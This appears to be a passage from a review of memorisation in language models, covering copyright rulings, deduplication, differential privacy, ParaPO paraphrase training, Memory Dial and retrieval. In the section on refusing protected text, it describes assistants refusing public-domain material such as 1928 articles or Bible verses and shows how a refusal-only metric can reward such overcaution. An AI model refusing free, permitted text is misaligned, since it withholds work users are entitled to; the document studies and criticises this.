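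An English court decided the other way in a case between the picture agency Getty Images and Stability AI, holding that an image-generating model was not an infringing copy of the pictures. The two rulings concern different laws and different kinds of model, so they don't directly contradict each other. US courts have not yet faced the question. They have mostly considered whether training is fair use, and two California judges said in 2025 that it was, one of them stressing how little evidence of market harm the plaintiffs had offered. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reported on 11 November 2026 that the judge in the New York case had accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. He had not yet ruled on fair use at that date.

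The legal stakes are highest for models that anyone can download. If Llama 3.1 is a copy of *Harry Potter*, every download distributes another copy, and *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* gives one million downloads as a conservative estimate. US damages can reach $150,000 for each infringed work, so a thousand memorised books could cost a developer $150 million, and a court could order the destruction of the model. However, authors may struggle to bring such claims as a group, because memorisation varies so much, even between books by the same author, that each work may need its own evidence.

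### Refusing protected text without refusing free text

OpenAI says it trains its models to refuse requests for verbatim copies of old news articles. Like a filter, a refusal leaves the text in the model, and it can also withhold text that nobody owns. The publishers' claims go back to articles from 1928, and US copyright in those expired by the end of 2023. Refusing to recite one today protects no one and is unhelpful to a historian who wants the exact wording. The same goes for *The Great Gatsby* or a verse from the King James Bible.

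A rule based only on a work's age would wrongly treat some protected works as free to copy. *1984*, for example, is more than 75 years old and still protected in the United States. A sensible application of the law depends on the publication date, the country, the amount requested and the reason for the request. Often only some of these are known. When that leaves the answer unclear, the model could quote a few lines and summarise the rest, which would satisfy many users with little harm to the author.

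An evaluator can test for both mistakes by asking an assistant for 100 protected passages and 100 free ones of similar length and fame. The underlying model should be able to complete all 200 when nothing blocks it, because otherwise a failure to recite may just mean that the model never memorised the text. Suppose one assistant refuses 95 of the protected passages and 60 of the free ones, while another refuses 90 and 5. The first would rank higher if the evaluator counted only refusals of protected passages, although it refuses just five more of those and 55 more of the free ones.

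## Treating the classes differently in training and use

Evaluators can check whether an assistant withholds the right text by comparing its refusals of protected and free passages. They can test any remedy for memorisation in a similar way, by taking labelled passages that a model can reproduce, applying the remedy, and repeating the extraction test on each class. For example, a remedy treats the classes differently if it cuts the reproduction of patients' details by 90% and of guidelines by 5%, but not if it cuts both by 90%, which it would have done without any labels.

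Li and colleagues recommend different remedies for each class, but they tested only early stopping. The evidence for the other remedies comes from studies that didn't use the three classes.

### Removing duplicates

Deduplication software searches the training data for repeated text and keeps one copy. It suits boilerplate because, according to research that Xiong and colleagues review, memorisation rises faster than the number of copies. They also cite a tenfold reduction in memorisation from removing near-duplicates as well as exact copies.

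Removing exact copies alone does much less. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the experiment by Liu and colleagues with a model of about 1.5 billion parameters. They chose 1,000 sequences that an earlier version of the model had memorised, removed every exact copy from the training data and trained the model again. The retrained model still completed 74.4% of them word for word, compared with about 40% in the original experiment. Their examples of memorised text include typical boilerplate, such as a software licence and an advertisement for a family-history website. Ordinary deduplication would probably do no better, because it leaves one copy in place.

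Shilov and colleagues examined SlimPajama, a large collection of training text whose creators had already removed duplicate documents. A passage with 1,000 exact copies had, on average, another 3,000 copies with about 10% of the tokens changed. Each altered copy adds 0.6 to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy. If the contributions simply add up, the passage has the effect of 2,800 to 3,400 exact copies. Deleting 999 of the exact copies would reduce that effect by only about a third.

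A looser filter would catch more boilerplate, but it could also remove useful standard text such as the cefepime warning. *FictionalQA* (2025) cites evidence that models are better at answering knowledge questions about people or things that appear more often in the training data, and that careful deduplication often improves a model overall. A model's average scores could therefore improve even if it loses a particular warning.

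Deduplication removes repeated text whether or not it is useful, so labels can help. A developer could use them to exempt drug warnings from deduplication and to delete every copy of the WikiDoc disclaimer instead of keeping one.

### Protecting patients' details

De-identification software replaces names, dates and other identifiers before training. It is fairly selective because it leaves most of the medical content in place, though it can remove an exact age or date that matters to a diagnosis. Its weakness is that it misses some identifiers. The detector that Li and colleagues used missed 128 details in 200 outputs, and most of these would presumably have stayed in the training records if it had been used to clean them.

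In *Learning to Diagnose Privately*, Bhattacharjee, Tian and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2, a small older model, on radiology reports. When given part of a report, the model output the exact size of a finding, 24 by 17 mm, which is a detail that no list of identifiers covers. In other cases, it went on to output the next patient's report.

Differentially private training instead limits how much any one record can affect the model. For any possible result, such as the model outputting a particular sentence, it guarantees that

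P(result after training with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result after training without it) + δ

where δ is a very small allowance for failure. The setting ε determines the protection. At ε = 0.1, one record can make a result at most about 1.1 times as likely, leaving δ aside. At ε = 1 the limit is 2.7 times, and at ε = 10 it is about 22,000 times.

At each training step, the software works out how each record would change the model's parameters. It shrinks any change above a fixed size, adds the changes together and adds random noise to the total. The noise mostly hides a detail from one patient's record, but not a pattern that thousands of records share.

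Bhattacharjee and colleagues used this method to train small models to label chest X-ray reports with findings such as pneumonia. With ε = 10, the F1 score was 0.89, compared with 0.90 for the same fine-tuning method without the privacy protection and 0.96 for adjusting all the model's parameters without protection. The noise lowered the score by only 0.01, but ε = 10 is a loose limit, which they call "moderate" in one place and weak in another. A model that only assigns labels also has little need to recall exact wording, so the result is limited evidence of how much the noise would harm a model that writes text. Xiong and colleagues report that strict settings often reduce performance and that the extra computing makes the method hard to use on large models.

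Useful recall falls most for rare cases. If a model trained without the beekeeper's report would mention heart failure in 0.1% of its answers about Tarvolin, training on the report with ε = 1 could raise this to about 0.27% at most. This protects the beekeeper's identity well, but it also means that doctors hardly ever see the warning. The model could still memorise the WikiDoc disclaimer, because it appears in many documents.

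The guarantee also applies to one record at a time. If a patient has three separate notes, ε = 1 allows their combined effect to reach a factor of about 20. Bhattacharjee and colleagues merged each patient's reports in one of their datasets, which avoids this problem.

### Why stopping early can't separate harm from benefit

Li and colleagues saved a copy of Med-Llama-3 after each pass through the hospital records. For each copy, they measured memorisation of the training records, prediction error on a second set of records and diagnostic accuracy on a third.

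| Passes completed | Memorisation rate | Prediction error on unseen records | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or 4 | Already much higher | Still falling | Still below its peak |
| 7 | 7.53% | Lowest | Highest |
| 10 | 11.61% | Above its minimum | Below its peak |

The 7.53% equals the rate that the paper reports elsewhere for this model with 100-token prefixes, up from 0.06% before fine-tuning. Stopping after the seventh pass instead of the tenth avoids about 35% of the final memorisation and also gives better diagnoses.

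The other 65% built up during the same seven passes that improved the diagnoses. Stopping after the third would avoid some of it but would make the diagnoses less accurate. Each pass covers every record, so a developer can't stop training on patients' names after two passes and continue training on the links between symptoms and diseases until the seventh.

These results show that the number of passes is too blunt a control to separate diagnostic accuracy from memorisation, not that the model had to memorise records to diagnose better. Measuring memorisation after every pass is still worthwhile, because accuracy may level off before it peaks. If the fifth pass gives nearly the same accuracy as the seventh with much less memorisation, the developer can reasonably choose the fifth.

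### What later fine-tuning leaves in place

A developer might hope that training on a new task would overwrite unwanted text. Li and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the smaller Meditron on exam questions and then repeating the extraction test on its earlier training data. On clinical guidelines, the rate of 50-token matches fell only from 8.85% to 7.90%. (One sentence in the paper gives these figures in the opposite order, but its main results table supports this one.)

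Similar rates don't prove that the model reproduced the same passages before and after. The researchers therefore calculated the overlap:

overlap = passages matched both before and after / passages matched before, after or both

With 50-token prefixes, the paper's percentages are consistent with 140 passages matching both before and after fine-tuning, 37 matching only before and 18 only after. The overlap is 140/195, or 71.8%. With 500-token prefixes, the overlap is 87.2%, which is the basis for the paper's statement that up to 87% of memorised content remains.

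That statement slightly understates how much remains, because the denominator includes passages that the model matched only after fine-tuning. Of the 177 passages the model matched before fine-tuning, it still matched 140 (79%) afterwards. With 500-token prefixes, the figure is about 93%. The overlap was lower for MEDLINE abstracts, between 50% and 76%, but there were few matches. The 76% appears to be 25 of 33 passages.

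The 18 new guideline passages are unlikely to have come from the exam questions. More likely, fine-tuning slightly changed the model's probabilities, so that greedy decoding now followed the original text to the end. The reverse could have happened to some of the 37 "lost" passages, so the model may still hold them.

The guideline matches that Li and colleagues found included both drug information and disclaimers, and most of the matches persisted, though the study doesn't divide the overlap by class. Persistence helps a developer who wants to keep the drug information, but it is a problem for one who finds patients' details in a model and hopes that another round of fine-tuning will remove them. Xiong and colleagues cite work in which further fine-tuning made a model more likely to reveal personal information from its earlier training.

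### Training a model to paraphrase

Developers can also leave the text in the model and make it less likely to appear. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025), in *ParaPO*, short for "paraphrase preference optimization", did this in three steps:

1. They gave the model the first 64 tokens of a million web documents and compared its next 32 tokens with the original. They kept the 16,000 passages with the closest matches.
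2. A larger model rewrote each passage in different words with the same meaning.
3. They trained the first model to favour the paraphrase over the original.

The third step uses direct preference optimisation, a common way to train a model on pairs of better and worse texts. For an original x and a paraphrase y, the training minimises

loss = −log σ(β × [log(P(y)/P₀(y)) − log(P(x)/P₀(x))])

P is the probability under the model being trained, and P₀ is the probability under the model before this training. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the effect. Both ratios start at 1, which gives a loss of about 0.69. The loss falls as the paraphrase gains probability relative to the original.

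On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, ParaPO reduced the share of book excerpts that the model could largely complete from 15.6% to 1.6%, a drop of 90%. The model's success at reciting well-known poems and the openings of public-domain books fell from 26.5% to 1.5%, a drop of 94%. The basic method therefore does not distinguish between copying from books and recalling famous quotations. Scores for knowledge, mathematics and reasoning also fell by about three to five points.

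The researchers then developed a variant that uses the system prompt, a standing instruction that the operator gives the model before the user's message. Each training pair came with either "Copying: No" or "Copying: Yes", chosen at random. With "Yes", they reversed the pair, so that the model learned to favour the original. They also mixed in ordinary preference data to protect the model's other abilities. These are the results for Tulu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 trained to follow instructions:

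| | Web passages largely completed | Copied 11-word runs in creative writing | Famous texts recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.9% | 8.7% | 28.0% |
| Original model with an instruction not to copy | 16.0% | 8.4% | 17.3% |
| Basic ParaPO | 15.7% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Variant with "Copying: No" | 7.6% | 6.3% | 10.5% |
| Variant with "Copying: Yes" | 16.1% | 8.6% | 27.5% |

Permission to copy restored almost all the quotations, which shows that the text had stayed in the model. It also raised copying in creative writing back to 8.6%. The switch therefore can't separate classes of text. An operator can choose "Yes" for a request to recite the Gettysburg Address and "No" for a request to write a story, but "Yes" also lets the model copy texts that it ought not to quote. Choosing "No" also lowered one score for following instructions from 78.2 to 71.9 and another from 32.8 to 23.9.

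The quotation test is also lenient. An answer passes if a little over half of the first 50 words match in the right order, which would not satisfy someone who wants a verse of scripture. ParaPO mainly reduces long copies. In creative writing, five-word runs that also occur in a large collection of web text remained about as common as before. A patient's name or phone number is shorter than that, so a hospital shouldn't rely on ParaPO to protect it.

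A developer could use labels to make the method more selective, always favouring the original for current drug instructions and the paraphrase for protected novels instead of assigning permission at random. Chen and colleagues did not test this, but they did test unlearning, which trains a model to stop reproducing chosen texts. Llama 3.1's completion of the chosen book excerpts fell to almost nothing, but its recall of famous texts, which the researchers had not set out to remove, also fell from 26.5% to 17.0%.

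### Making memorisation stronger on purpose

For some text, a developer may want more memorisation. *Memory Dial*, the training method by Zhang and Emami, provides a setting for this, called α:

total loss = (1 − α) × ordinary loss + α × sharpened loss

The ordinary loss is higher when the model gives the correct next token a lower probability. The sharpened loss is calculated in the same way, but only after dividing the model's raw scores for all tokens by 0.1, which makes the gaps between them ten times larger. Suppose a leaflet continues with "one", but the model scores "two" one point higher and gives every other word a negligible probability. The ordinary probability of "one" is 27%, for a loss of 1.3. After sharpening, the probability is about 0.005% and the loss is 10. If "one" scores a point higher than "two" instead, the sharpened loss is almost zero. Adding the sharpened loss therefore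 pushes the model to score the exact next word clearly above the others.

Zhang and Emami tested six models on five benchmarks, and accuracy on questions in the training data rose with α in all 30 combinations. Across the full range of α, the average gain was about 10 percentage points for the smallest model and 21 for the largest. In one example, GPT-2 correctly completed Oscar Wilde's line about being in the gutter only at the highest of the three α settings shown. As accuracy rose, repeated answers to the same prompt became less varied.

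They argue that users sometimes need faithful recitation. Their examples include sacred texts, legal clauses, medical warnings, and tools for endangered languages, where a model should retain rare words and forms. This is a convincing argument against treating all memorisation as a fault. The experiments give it less support, because they mostly measured answers to multiple-choice questions, not whether a model could recite a long text word for word.

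Memory Dial also cannot distinguish a sacred text from a medical record. In the ordinary training text, the probability of rare sequences rose even more than that of common ones, and a patient's details are likely to be in the rare ones. Zhang and Emami warn against high settings on private data. A lower setting does not protect that data either, because α = 0 is ordinary training with its usual memorisation.

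In principle, a developer could use a high α for passages labelled beneficial and zero for everything else, since the loss is a sum over individual tokens. The experiments used one setting throughout each training run, so it is unknown how well this would work.

### Controls while the model is in use

Some remedies act only when the model generates text. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, note that many methods alter a model's computation everywhere and so make unrelated predictions worse. Their method checks for internal signs of verbatim recall and corrects the computation only where those signs are strong. It suppressed memorised text about as well as strong alternatives, with 10 to 100 times less computing than methods that require optimisation. This spares text that the model isn't reciting, but useful recall, such as a dosage instruction, could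 trigger the correction as well as harmful recall, such as a patient's history.

An output filter can use the labels to decide which memorised passages to block. Xiong and colleagues describe a filter that checks each continuation against a list of word sequences from the training data and blocks any match. A developer could restrict the list to passages labelled harmful, so that the filter would not block guidelines and licences. The main weakness is that a small change in wording gets past the filter. The operator must also store the list securely, since it contains the text the filter is meant to protect.

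Retrieval reduces the need for memorised text. For example, a hospital can keep its guidelines in a searchable collection, and a program can find the relevant passages and add them to the prompt. The hospital can then replace an old guideline without retraining the model, and the model can cite the source and date in its answer. Li and colleagues recommend exploring retrieval but report no results for it. The editing experiment by Merullo and colleagues gives some indirect support, because after editing, their model lost much less of its ability to answer from a supplied text than from memory.

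Retrieval could therefore make it more practical to use remedies that don't distinguish useful memorisation from harmful memorisation. If the prompt supplies the exact dose, it matters less that ParaPO or private training has weakened the model's recall of it. The developer would still have to check that a model trained to paraphrase copies the dose correctly, because Chen and colleagues tested recall from training, not copying from a supplied document. The search can also return the wrong passage, and even GPT-5.6 Sol often left out part of a guideline revision it had been given.

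Patients' records need more care than guidelines, because a model can repeat a retrieved record as easily as a memorised one. But a hospital can delete a record from a searchable collection, or allow only the doctors treating that patient to retrieve it. It can't set such permissions for a record that the model has memorised.
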